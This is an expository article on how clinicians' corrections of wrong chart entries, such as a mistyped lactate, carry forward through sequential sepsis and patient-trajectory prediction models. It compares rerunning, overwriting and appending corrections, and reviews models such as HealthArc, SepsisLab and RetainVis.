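# Clinician Corrections to Sequential Medical Prediction Models and Their Effect on Later Predictions

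## Sequential clinical predictors and the points at which a clinician can correct them

A sequential predictor is a model that makes repeated predictions about one patient as new information arrives. Hospitals use such models to watch for patients who are getting worse, often from sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each prediction draws on the record so far, so one wrong entry can distort many predictions in a row. A clinician who notices the error can try to correct it, but whether that helps depends on where the correction is entered and how the model uses it afterwards.

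In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman is admitted to hospital with pneumonia, and a model recalculates her risk of developing sepsis every hour, on the hour. At 14:20 the laboratory reports a lactate of 6.1 mmol/L. Blood lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen; a normal value is below about 2, and 6.1 is alarming. Her true value is 1.6, but somebody typed the digits in the wrong order. Her predicted risk jumps from 4% to 19% at 15:00 and stays near 19% at 16:00 and 17:00. At 17:30 a doctor finds her sitting up and eating, doubts the lactate result, rings the laboratory and learns of the mistake.

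The lactate is one of the model's inputs, along with her pulse, blood pressure, age, medicines and other data from the record. The prediction horizon is the future period each prediction covers. If the horizon is six hours, the 15:00 prediction covers the period up to 21:00 and the 16:00 prediction the period up to 22:00. Some models also keep a patient state, an internal summary of the patient's history that they carry from one time step to the next. In such a model, the false lactate has already altered the summary by 17:30, and correcting the chart entry does not by itself undo that change. A correction can affect only the later predictions, from 18:00 onward.

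*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes models that use 24 hours of intensive-care data to predict, every hour, whether sepsis will begin within six hours. With a 24-hour window, a single wrong value could be an input to 24 consecutive predictions before it drops out. The dataset held 6.4 million hourly measurements from 123,413 stays, or about 52 per stay, so one typing error could be an input to nearly half the predictions for an average patient.

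Laboratories rarely find errors in results they have already reported. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites an analysis in which laboratories corrected 0.01% of reported results. At that rate, a physician who receives 1,000 results a week, the upper figure given in the review, would see about one corrected result every ten weeks. Records showed that someone had informed the responsible person in only 58% of cases. Under the Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, laboratories should withdraw the wrong report at once, label both the old and new reports clearly, and inform the physician. These steps get the correct result to a person, but the correction must also reach any sequential predictor that has already used the wrong one.

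### The models now in use

The most widely deployed sequential predictors are risk scores that software recomputes at a fixed interval. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells one for sepsis. Its second version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using it as of August 2025. The model is a large collection of decision trees, which carry no patient state from one score to the next. They calculate each score from the current inputs alone, so past events affect a score only if those inputs record them, as the day's highest pulse does.

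Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego. The language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms when COMPOSER's score alone is inconclusive. Each hour, the system pulls fresh data on every active patient and writes its score back into the record, where a high score triggers an alert to a nurse.

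Other models, mostly still in research, do carry a patient state. *A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents HealthArc, which revises its state whenever a measurement arrives and lets the state evolve by learned rules in between. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) presents EHR-WM, which predicts the patient's state in six-hour steps from the previous states and the medicines given. Researchers have started calling these systems medical world models, though the label is looser than the literature suggests. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met its strict definition. It describes most current work as retrospective,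 confined to one task, or preclinical.

Other models generate whole patient timelines. They treat a chart as a sequence of coded events and learn to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Federated Timeline Synthesis* (2025) describes estimating the probability of an event by generating N simulated futures from the same chart, counting the number M that contain the event, and dividing M by N. If 19 of 100 futures for the pneumonia patient contain sepsis, her estimated risk is 19%. All 100 futures start from a chart that contains the false lactate.

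Epic's Curiosity is the largest effort of this kind to come near ordinary hospital use. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with about 4.3 billion parameters, trained on data from a collection of more than 300 million patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), twenty organisations were working to validate it in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027.

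### Where a correction can enter

A correction is a clinician's replacement of a value the model is using with one the clinician believes is true. Papers often call this an intervention, which is unfortunate, because doctors use the same word for treatment (Zhou and colleagues do as well). A correction can enter a sequential predictor at four places:

- The record: the doctor changes the lactate from 6.1 to 1.6 in the data that the model takes as input.
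- An inferred concept: the doctor overrules a named clinical finding, such as an irregular lesion margin, that the model has inferred on the way to its final prediction.
- The patient state: someone changes the internal summary itself, or has the software rebuild it from the corrected history.
- The text a language model reads: the doctor amends a note, or adds a message that the lactate was a typing error.

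Not every model offers all four points of correction. A clinician can correct a concept only if the model exposes its findings. The usual design for this is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then makes its final prediction from them. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes the model's key component as a layer in which each node corresponds to one human-understandable concept. A patient state usually has no such labels. In EHR-WM it is a list of 128 numbers, and no doctor could identify which one the false lactate had distorted, so in practice clinicians will mostly correct the state through the record or the text.

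Whether a correction has any effect can depend on where the clinician makes it. Shashikumar and colleagues built a system that uses a language model only when COMPOSER's score, which runs from 0 to 1, is between 0.5 and 0.75. In that range, the system sends an alert if severe sepsis ranks among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Above 0.75, it sends an alert whatever the notes contain. A doctor who amends a misleading note could therefore stop a false alert for a patient at 0.6, but not for a patient at 0.8, where only a change to the numerical record would help.

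### Corrections, what-if edits and treatments

Clinicians also change a model's inputs for reasons other than correcting errors. A what-if edit is a change made to see how the prediction would respond, without claiming that the new value is true. SepsisLab, the system in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), supports these edits. It shows a patient's current sepsis risk and the risk over the next four hours, and recommends the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce its uncertainty. Clinicians can then try a possible result, such as a lactate of 4, to see how it would change the prediction before anyone performs the test.

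A correction and a what-if edit can look identical on screen, because the doctor can enter both in the same box with the same keystrokes. But a correction should persist into every later prediction, while a what-if edit should be discarded when the doctor closes the window. A system that didn't distinguish them would either lose true corrections or fill the record with invented values.

A treatment changes the patient, while correcting a charted value changes only the model's information about her. Suppose the chart shows a systolic blood pressure of 80, which is dangerously low, and the nurse discovers that the cuff was the wrong size and the real figure is 120. Changing the 80 to 120 corrects the record. But if the 80 was right, and the pressure rose to 120 an hour after the doctor gave fluids, the record should hold both readings because both were true. A patient who has just needed fluids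 to keep her pressure up is in more danger than one whose pressure was never low, so a model that cannot distinguish these two histories will get at least one of them wrong.

Some designs handle measurements and treatments differently. HealthArc uses measurements to revise the patient state directly, while treatments change only how that state develops afterward. Timeline generators are less explicit about the difference. Fan and colleagues observe that they generally put treatments in the same stream of events as outcomes, which leaves implicit that a treatment is something done to the patient.

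Even when a model handles treatments separately, simulating a treatment is a poor guide to its effect. Lee and colleagues warn that running EHR-WM forward with different medicines does not estimate their causal effects. The model learned from records in which doctors chose which patients received which treatments. If doctors gave fluids mostly to patients they already suspected of having sepsis, a model could associate fluids with sepsis and predict a higher risk when someone adds fluids to the simulation.

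### Three questions that need different evidence

Researchers can test whether a correction affects later predictions by running the model with and without it and comparing the outputs, even if they don't know what happened to the patient. Some corrections have no effect. Curiosity, for example, sorts each numerical laboratory result into one of 30 ranges and discards the exact figure, so a correction that stays within a range changes nothing. Its predecessor had only ten ranges, each holding a tenth of all results, and Nagarathnam and colleagues point out that a mildly raised value and a critical one could fall in the same range. In that case, a doctor could have replaced the critical value with the mildly raised one without changing the model's input.

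It is harder to tell whether a correction makes later predictions more accurate, because the clinician may be mistaken. Researchers have to compare both sets of predictions with what happened to the patients. Many experiments use simulated corrections, in which software inserts the reference value or a scripted message in place of a clinician's own correction. These are inexpensive and repeatable, and they show how much a model could improve if the corrections were always right. Clinicians have no reference value to copy and may also miss the error or fix the wrong entry, so a gain from simulated corrections is better read as an optimistic estimate of the gain from real ones.

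A more accurate prediction does not necessarily improve care, because it can come too late or staff can ignore it. Showing that care improves requires comparing what happens to patients with and without the system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for the COMPOSER model in two emergency departments. After COMPOSER's alerts went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected from earlier trends. The comparison was before-and-after rather than randomised. It also evaluated the alerts as a whole, so it provides no evidence that correcting the model saves lives.

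### How studies score the predictions

Four measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and macro F1 averages this score over all possible outcomes, counting rare and common ones equally. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop the condition.

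Accuracy alone is misleading when the outcome is rare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and 3.3% involved sepsis. A model that never raised an alarm would have been 96.7% accurate but missed every case. F1 is low for such a model because it combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. When Shashikumar and colleagues added the language model to COMPOSER, the share of sepsis cases it found barely changed (72.9% before, 72.1% after), but the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, and F1 for sepsis rose from 34.5% to 61.0%.

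A model can also have a high AUROC but poor calibration, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, for example, a score of 60 out of 100 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A doctor who reads the score as a probability may badly misjudge a patient's risk, even if the model ranks every patient correctly.

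Models that predict repeatedly are also harder to evaluate, because their measured accuracy depends on whether they are scored per hospitalisation or per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues scored Epic's sepsis model both ways on the same hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they tested each hourly prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The number of false alerts for every true one rose from about 6 to about 24. They argue that the per-hospitalisation method overstates the model's accuracy, because it uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, but the highest score from the entire stay for everyone else. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap at four other health systems, where the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per hospital encounter and 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions with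 a four-hour horizon, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the hospital and the method.

The choice of method can affect whether the AUROC reflects a correction. The pneumonia patient never develops sepsis, so the per-patient method would represent her whole stay by its highest score, the false 19% from the afternoon. Even if the doctor's correction at 17:30 fixed every prediction from 18:00 until she went home, her contribution to that AUROC would not change.

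## How a correction carries forward to later predictions

When the doctor corrects the pneumonia patient's lactate from 6.1 to 1.6 at 17:30, the effect on the 18:00 prediction depends on how the software applies the correction. It can change the old entry and rerun every update since then, overwrite the 17:30 patient state, or append a new entry that marks the old one as wrong, but each method leaves something uncorrected.

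### Rerun, overwrite or append

Engineers who track moving vehicles have a similar problem when a sensor reading arrives late. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes software that, after every update, saves a snapshot of its state and the measurements that went into it. When a reading is older than the current estimate, the software returns to the last snapshot from before that reading and reruns everything since then in order. For the pneumonia patient, that would mean restoring the 14:00 state, replacing 6.1 with 1.6 and replaying the afternoon.

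A rerun gives the model the state it would have had without the typing error, provided that the rest of the record would have been the same, but often the error has changed later entries too. If the 19% risk at 15:00 led a doctor to start antibiotics, the rerun will include them because they were actually given. A model that has learned to associate antibiotics with sepsis may then overestimate her risk at 18:00, even with the right lactate.

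A rerun also needs the old measurements. Most real tracking systems don't store them, according to Zhang (2011), who develops a way to remove an old measurement's effect using only the saved estimates and their uncertainties in *GMTI radar track segment association and out-of-sequence measurement processing*. The method's advantage over an earlier shortcut was largest when the measurement was nearly an outlier, much like a lactate of 6.1 in a woman who is sitting up and eating. Hospitals do keep old measurements, so a rerun should usually be possible if the vendor's software supports it. Even a model without a patient state can need a partial rerun. If one of its inputs is the day's highest lactate, the software has to recalculate that figure after the correction, or it will stay at 6.1 until midnight.

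Overwriting is quicker, but somebody has to know what the state should be. Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, present a language-model system for intensive care whose patient state is at least readable. It consists of five scores, for circulation, breathing, kidneys, metabolism and inflammation. A doctor could in principle lower the metabolic score by hand, though Qu and Färber didn't test this. The difficulty is that errors spread: in Vital Trace, repeated low blood pressure together with a rising lactate can raise the circulation score. A doctor who reset only the metabolic score would miss that part of the error. (TRACE, a model for linked measurements across scans and visits, is aimed at this kind of problem.)

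In EHR-WM, overwriting can even reverse the error. Lee and colleagues predict the next state from the current state and the change since the previous one:

ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + F(zₜ, aₜ) · (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

Here z is the patient state, a is the list of medicines the patient received, and F is a learned matrix that determines how much of the last change carries into the next step. In a simplified version, the state is one number instead of 128, and F is 0.5. If the current and previous states are both 10 too high and someone corrects only the current one, the model computes a change that is 10 too low. Its next state is then 5 too low, the one after that is 7.5 too low, and without new data the forecast approaches 10 too low. The software would have to correct both states to avoid this.

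Appending the correction is the easiest method to build, and it preserves the history, so staff can still see which values the model had at 15:00. But the false value stays among the inputs. If the new entry is just a second lactate of 1.6, the chart now shows a dangerous lactate that cleared within hours, not one that was always normal. A note that the 6.1 was a typing error would make this clear to a human reader, but a model must have learned what such notes mean, and it will have had few examples because laboratories rarely correct a result. Adding a correction to a language model's context is also a form of appending and has the same weakness.

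### How long an error lasts

A model whose state is a single number is enough to work out how fast an error fades. Suppose the true value changes by a factor a at each step, and the model has the right value of a but starts with an error e₀. Two things then happen to the error at every step:

1. The model moves its estimate forward by the factor a, which multiplies the error by a as well.
2. The model compares its estimate with a new measurement and closes a fraction K of the gap. If the measurement is accurate, a fraction 1 − K of the error remains.

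So each step multiplies the error by a(1 − K), and after k steps it is

eₖ = [a(1 − K)]ᵏ · e₀

This is a simplified Kalman filter, a method Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A full Kalman filter also recalculates K at each step, raising it when the filter's estimate is uncertain and lowering it when the measurements are noisy. Noise doesn't affect the derivation if e is the difference between two runs of the same model, one with the false entry and one without, because the same noise enters both runs and cancels.

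With a = 0.9, an error of 10 falls to about 7.3 after three steps without measurements. If a new measurement arrives at every step and K = 0.3, it falls to about 2.5 over the same three steps. The error halves every 6.6 steps without measurements and every 1.5 steps with them.

A wrong baseline fact, by contrast, adds new error each time the model uses it. Suppose the record has the wrong age for the patient, and this adds 1 unit of error at every step before the new measurement removes a fraction K of the total. Measurements limit the error but can't bring it to zero. With the same a and K, the error rises from zero and settles at (1 − K)/[1 − a(1 − K)], or about 1.9 units. Without measurements, it would settle at 10.

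| Steps | One wrong entry, no measurements | One wrong entry, K = 0.3 | Wrong baseline fact, K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 1.9 |

By the sixth step, the incorrect baseline fact causes a larger error than a single entry that began with an error of 10. Overwriting the state would help only until the next step reintroduced the mistake, so someone has to correct the fact at its source.

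A higher K also lets more of a measurement's error into the state. A measurement that is wrong by 10 moves the state by 3 if K is 0.3, but by only 1 if K is 0.1. Six steps later, however, the higher K leaves the smaller error, about 0.19 compared with 0.28. If a is above 1, as it might be for a quantity that grows faster and faster in a deteriorating patient, an error shrinks only if K is larger than 1 − 1/a, which is about 0.09 for a = 1.1.

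The same model gives a rough comparison of the three methods. Suppose the doctor finds the mistake after three steps, when 2.5 of the original error of 10 remains. A rerun removes all of it. Overwriting the state does too, because the state is a single number, but the doctor must enter the current correct value, not the one from three steps ago. Appending a reading that the model treats as an ordinary measurement removes only 30% of the remaining error, leaving 1.75.

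An early correction therefore matters most when the error fades slowly and new measurements are rare. Removing the wrong entry after one step instead of six prevents errors totaling about 37 without measurements, but only about 15 with K = 0.3. When a baseline fact is wrong, each further step of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. A false pulse reading in intensive care may do its harm in the first prediction or two, because the next reading arrives within minutes, and a correction an hour later will change little.

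### HealthArc

HealthArc, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026, applies the Kalman idea to whole hospital records. Its patient state z is a list of 256 numbers, and it processes each new chart entry in four steps:

1. The state evolves from the last update to the present by a learned rule, dz/dt = f(z, u, ξ). Here u represents the most recently recorded treatments, and ξ represents baseline facts such as sex and date of birth. The result is z⁻, the state just before the update.
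2. A neural network G predicts the next observation from that state, as G(z⁻).
3. A language model converts the text of the actual entry, for instance a lactate of 6.1 mmol/L, into a list of numbers e. HealthArc puts the observed and predicted lists on a common scale N and subtracts: r = N(e) − N(G(z⁻)).
4. The gap r changes the state: z⁺ = z⁻ + C(z⁻, r), where C(z⁻, r) = F(z⁻, r) ⊙ tanh(Wr). F is a network that proposes a change for each of the 256 numbers, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. If the prediction was exactly right, r is zero, tanh(Wr) is zero, and the state stays as it was.

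C plays the same role as K in the one-number model, but it depends on the current state and the kind of observation, so errors don't all fade at the same rate. If the false lactate has moved the pneumonia patient's state towards shock, her next normal blood pressure will probably move it part of the way back, while a normal sodium might hardly change it. The number of chances to correct an error also varies widely between hospitals. In the first 36 hours, test patients in eICU, a database from many American hospitals, had entries at an average of 317 separate times. The average was 13 in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single Boston hospital.

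An error can also sit outside z. HealthArc keeps u fixed until the next recorded treatment, so a wrongly charted drug would go on steering the state until then, and ξ enters at every step, like the wrong age above. The forecasts of individual measurements have a further input. For a variable with a previous measurement, the forecast τ hours ahead is

ŷ(τ) = b + [1 − exp(−sτ)] · ỹ(τ)

where b is the last recorded value, s is a learned rate, and ỹ is the change that the model computes from the state. Close to τ = 0 the forecast is almost exactly b. If b is the false lactate, then fixing the state would still leave the forecast for the next hour near 6.1.

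Zhou and colleagues trained HealthArc on about 420,000 admissions. It used the first 36 hours of each stay to forecast 41 measurements and the risk of death in hospital over the following week. On the same inputs, its average error was 0.408 standard deviations in MIMIC-IV, against 0.437 for the best competing model, and 0.484 against 0.501 in eICU. Its concordance for mortality, which is read much like AUROC, was 0.814 against 0.808 in MIMIC-IV, a very small difference, and 0.747 against 0.657 in eICU. With the full structured record as input, concordance rose to 0.859 in MIMIC-IV and 0.783 in eICU.

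The longer forecasts, of about 17 and 21 days, are more relevant to corrections. HealthArc still forecast the measurements better than its competitors, but its survival probabilities were less accurate than those from a curve that gives every patient the same chance of survival. The model received data only from the first 36 hours, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these data had become out of date. They haven't yet tested giving the model later data.

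The study tested how well the model uses incoming observations and included no clinician corrections. Zhou and colleagues didn't insert false values to see how long they affected predictions, and HealthArc has no special way to withdraw an entry. A corrected lactate value would be added as another observation unless someone reran the patient's history from admission. The results therefore support using the gap between prediction and observation to track a patient's condition. It is reasonable to guess that this method also removes the effects of mistaken entries, but that would need to be tested.

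### Models that run on their own predictions

After its last observation, HealthArc predicts from its own state alone. Many forecasting models do the same over long stretches, predicting one step ahead and using each prediction as the next input. *PatientWM* (2026) describes such a run for patient records, in which the model receives no further observations. In the one-number model, this is the case K = 0. With no new observations to correct it, an error in the starting state carries into every later prediction. Correcting the chart partway through helps only if the software restarts the run. Overwriting the latest state isn't enough, because PatientWM also takes earlier predicted states as input, and those still contain the error.

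Such runs also compound the model's own errors. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) uses a simple example in which each value is φ times the last one plus noise, and the model's estimate of φ is off by a small amount δ. After h steps, the error is (φ + δ)ʰ − φʰ times the starting value. With φ = 0.98 and δ = 0.01, the error is 1% of the starting value after one step and about 10% after twelve. It peaks at about 25% near step 69 and then shrinks, because both the true and the predicted values approach zero. The paper's description of the result over 365 steps as exponential divergence is therefore too strong for a case like this. The error would grow without limit if the estimate of φ were above 1.

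A clinician can correct a wrong starting value but not a wrong φ, which is part of the model. Developers have two main remedies. They can train a separate predictor for each horizon, so that no prediction feeds into another, but *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) notes that these predictors become harder to fit as the horizon lengthens. Or they can keep the one-step model and train it on its own output. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (2026) does this with patient records and reports that this training mattered more for long runs than any single architecture choice. Lee and colleagues trained EHR-WM on observed states at first, then gradually mixed in predicted ones. Training collapsed when they left out the observed states.

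With that training, EHR-WM's prediction errors did little harm to its risk rankings. Lee and colleagues compared risk scores from predicted states with scores from states encoded from real observations. Across eleven tests of predicting when an event would happen, the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.014. This suggests that errors did not compound much, but both sets of scores started from the same record, so a false lactate value in that record would have affected both.

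### Correcting a forecast while it runs

Liu, Trimboli and Li (2026), in *AI-Augmented Adaptive Digital Twin Modeling for Brain Tumor Evolution Prediction*, tested what happens when a model receives real information during a run. They started with tumours from patients' brain scans and simulated each one's growth for 120 days. Their model combines an equation for how tumour cells multiply and spread with a neural network that adjusts the equation's output. When the model received the true tumour before each one-day prediction, the network cut the squared error by 84%. When the model ran on its own predictions for the full 120 days, the error was slightly higher than with the equation alone (0.00164 against 0.00157).

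Liu and colleagues then supplied the true tumour every day during the run, which reduced the error to 0.00089, 46% lower than for the same model without updates. When they supplied it every seventh day, the updated model located the tumour better than the equation alone but had 15% more squared error. They caution that the weekly schedule may not be the only cause, because the two experiments scored different days and the settings had been tuned for daily data. Most patients with a brain tumour are scanned far less often than once a week. The simulated corrections were also of the most favourable kind, because the supplied tumours came straight from the simulator and contained no errors.

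Liu and colleagues used each observation to retrain the network but did not update the patient state, so the run continued from the tumour it had already predicted. Retraining changes how the model predicts growth, so a mistaken scan could bias every later step, much as a wrong baseline fact would, until retraining on further scans corrected the error. Liu and colleagues mention the risk of overcorrecting from a few observations.

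Replacing a predicted value with a true one can also confuse the model that receives it. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, show why with a small example. In their system, each new value repeats the one from three steps earlier, but the model has access to only the two most recent values:

- The model receives 1 and 1. The hidden third value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best prediction is 0.
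- The model feeds the 0 back in, and its inputs are now 0 (latest) and 1. The right answer for the next step is 1.
- In the real data, an observed 0 after a 1 comes with a hidden third value of −1, so there the right answer is −1.

The same two numbers therefore require opposite predictions, depending on whether the 0 was observed or generated. Training on the numbers alone cannot resolve this ambiguity, but tagging each input as observed or generated does.

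The tag was much less dependable on real and simulated data. Green and colleagues trained models on a mixture of real values and the models' own predictions, with and without the tag, and compared them with ordinary training. They used a chaotic simulated series, electrical transformer temperatures and weather records, none of them clinical. On the transformer data, mixed training raised the error by 4% to 7% without the tag and lowered it by 4% to 14% with the tag. On the weather data, the tagged version had 58% more error over the early steps, with wide variation between runs. They use "correction" to mean this kind of training, and no person replaced any value. But their example also applies to clinicians. If a doctor types a true lactate into the middle of a forecast, the inputs become a mixture of observed and generated values that may never have appeared in the model's training. The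 software should at least record which values were observed and which were generated.

### Tracing an early value through later ones

A doctor who finds an old mistake may want to know which later values it affected. Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, propose a way to estimate this. Their model assigns each feature at each visit a contribution C, based on the feature's value and the weights that the model gives to that feature and that visit. It also calculates attention weights A, which measure how strongly the model draws on one visit when it processes another. The influence of feature i at visit t on feature j at a later visit t′ is the product

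I(t, i; t′, j) = C(t, i) × A(t, t′) × C(t′, j)

If the contributions are 0.5 and 0.4 and the attention weight is 0.2, the influence is 0.04. Linking the largest values from visit to visit gives a chain that leads to the final prediction. Li and Padman traced one such chain for a patient with chronic kidney disease. It started with stage 5 disease, the most severe stage, at one visit, passed through markers of severity and use of care at the next two visits, and ended at a high predicted risk of kidney failure.

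They tested the weights by hiding parts of the data. In a group of 1,422 kidney patients with eight visits each, hiding the visit with the highest weight changed the model's output by 0.42 on average (on the log-odds scale), compared with 0.08 for a visit with low weight. Hiding features gave the same pattern. This is decent evidence that C reflects what the model uses. But they didn't test the links between visits or features, so the results don't establish that one affected the next along the chains they drew. Two features can each have a large C, and so a large product, without one having affected the other inside the model.

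Li and Padman state that the chains are statistical associations, not causal pathways. A chain from stage 5 disease to later hospital costs doesn't show how much, if at all, preventing the disease would have reduced those costs. Their model also processes the visits both forwards and backwards, so the weight on an early visit can depend on what happened later. Correcting an entry at the sixth visit could therefore change the apparent influence of the second.

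The formula also misses a common type of mistake, the omission of a condition from the chart. C is proportional to the recorded value, so it is 0 for any feature recorded as 0. If the chart wrongly omits a patient's diabetes and the model codes that as 0, no chain will start from the error, however much it lowers her predicted risk. Running the model with and without the diabetes would reveal the effect.

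## Editing the patient record and supplying missing measurements

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) presents software that lets a medical expert add a missing diagnosis, such as diabetes, to a patient's chart and rerun the model in a few clicks. It was one of the first tools that let experts edit the inputs of a sequential predictor and immediately see the new prediction.

### Editing codes and dates in RetainVis

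RetainVis uses South Korean insurance records. It represents each visit as a list of 1,400 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every diagnosis, treatment or prescription code recorded then. One version of the model uses about six months of visits to predict whether the patient will later be diagnosed with heart failure, and another does the same for cataract.

The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes the visits one at a time and carries a patient state between them. It calculates the risk in four steps:

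1. Every code has a learned list of numbers. The model adds up the lists for all the codes at visit t to get vₜ. (It keeps a second set of lists for use in step 2.)
2. Two recurrent networks go through the visits, forwards and backwards, and set two weights from the codes and the number of days between visits. αₜ is a single number for the importance of the whole visit, and βₜ is a list that weights its contents. The values of α for all the visits add up to 1.
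3. The model adds up the weighted visits: o = Σ αₜ(βₜ ⊙ vₜ), with ⊙ as in HealthArc's equation.
4. It reduces o to a single score s and converts that to a risk, ŷ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives a risk of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

Since s is a weighted sum, the software can show how much each code at each visit added to it or took away.

In the tool's Patient Editor, a user can add or remove a code, or drag a visit to another date. Adding a code changes a 0 to a 1, and moving a visit changes the number of days between visits. The software then reruns the whole calculation, so no outdated patient state remains, and draws a new risk curve over the old one. Each point on the curve is based only on the visits up to that date. As in Li and Padman's model, editing one visit can change how much the other visits count.

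A third control changes the model instead of the record. The user selects codes that should count for more, and the software adjusts the learned lists from step 1 until they do, which takes less than a second. Those lists apply to every patient. After retraining on one or two patients, Kwon and colleagues found that the average predicted risk in a test set rose from 0.812 to 0.814, which they describe as an improvement. But a higher average doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are more accurate, because it would also rise if the model overestimated the risk of healthy people.

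The main example of editing has the same weakness. A fictional analyst examines a real patient who developed heart failure but whose predicted risk was only 0.076. She deletes some injuries and the painkillers that followed, moves the visits closer together, and tells the model to give more weight to high blood pressure and three other codes. The predicted risk rises to 0.600. But the injuries had happened, so deleting them was a what-if edit, not a correction. She also knew the diagnosis in advance, and the example doesn't separate the effect of her edits from the effect of the retraining. With that much freedom, she could probably have raised the score of a patient who never developed heart failure.

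The numerical tests evaluated only the model, not the editor. For heart failure, the model's AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.905 for the model it was based on. Without the gaps between visits, its AUROC was 0.946, so the dates a user can edit carry some information. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether the tool helps anyone solve a problem, and one of their medical experts thought that so much detail might burden doctors.

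### How SepsisLab ranks missing tests

Most gaps in a hospital record exist because a test was never done or hasn't been done yet. In the three datasets used in *SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), between 65% and 75% of all values were missing, including about 90% of lactate values. A model usually fills such gaps with estimates, so a clinician who supplies a real measurement is replacing an estimate rather than correcting an error.

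SepsisLab updates its predictions every hour. One recurrent network estimates each missing value from the rest of the record, along with a standard deviation σ for how far off the estimate might be. Yin and colleagues trained this network by hiding known values. A second recurrent network uses the measured and estimated values to predict the risk of sepsis within four hours.

The software then works out how much of the uncertainty in that risk comes from the gaps. If gᵢ is the amount by which the predicted risk changes when measurement i rises by one unit, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between measurements i and j, the variance due to missing values is approximately

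Uₓ ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ²σᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢgⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

SepsisLab ranks each missing test by its share of this total, gᵢ²σᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢgⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. A test ranks highly if its value is hard to guess and the prediction depends on it.

This example uses invented figures for the pneumonia patient on arrival, before any blood tests, and leaves out the correlations. Her estimated lactate has a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L, and each extra unit adds 4 percentage points to her predicted risk, so lactate contributes (4 × 1.5)² = 36 to the variance of that risk. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/dL and adds 6 points per unit, so it contributes 9. Sodium has a standard deviation of 4 mmol/L and adds 0.25 points per unit, so it contributes 1. The total variance is 46, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. Measuring lactate would reduce the standard deviation to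 3.2 points, while measuring creatinine would reduce it only to 6.1.

This arithmetic is accurate only if the risk changes in a nearly straight line as a measurement changes, which may not be true of a neural network. Yin and colleagues therefore add a training step that searches within two standard deviations of each estimate for the values where the straight-line approximation is worst, then reduces the error there. SepsisLab separately measures the uncertainty that comes from the model's learned parameters, which no blood test can reduce. In the first 15 hours after admission, missing values contributed more uncertainty than the parameters did.

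They say they are the first to study the uncertainty that missing values cause in a prediction model. That claim seems too strong, because Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, had already built a sepsis model that tracked uncertainty while filling in missing values.

The version of SepsisLab in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* ranks tests by drawing many possible results for each one, recalculating the prediction for each result, and averaging the remaining uncertainty. It uses a different measure to decide whether to recommend any tests at all, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. This measure is highest when p is 50%, so a patient with that risk would count as uncertain even with a complete set of tests.

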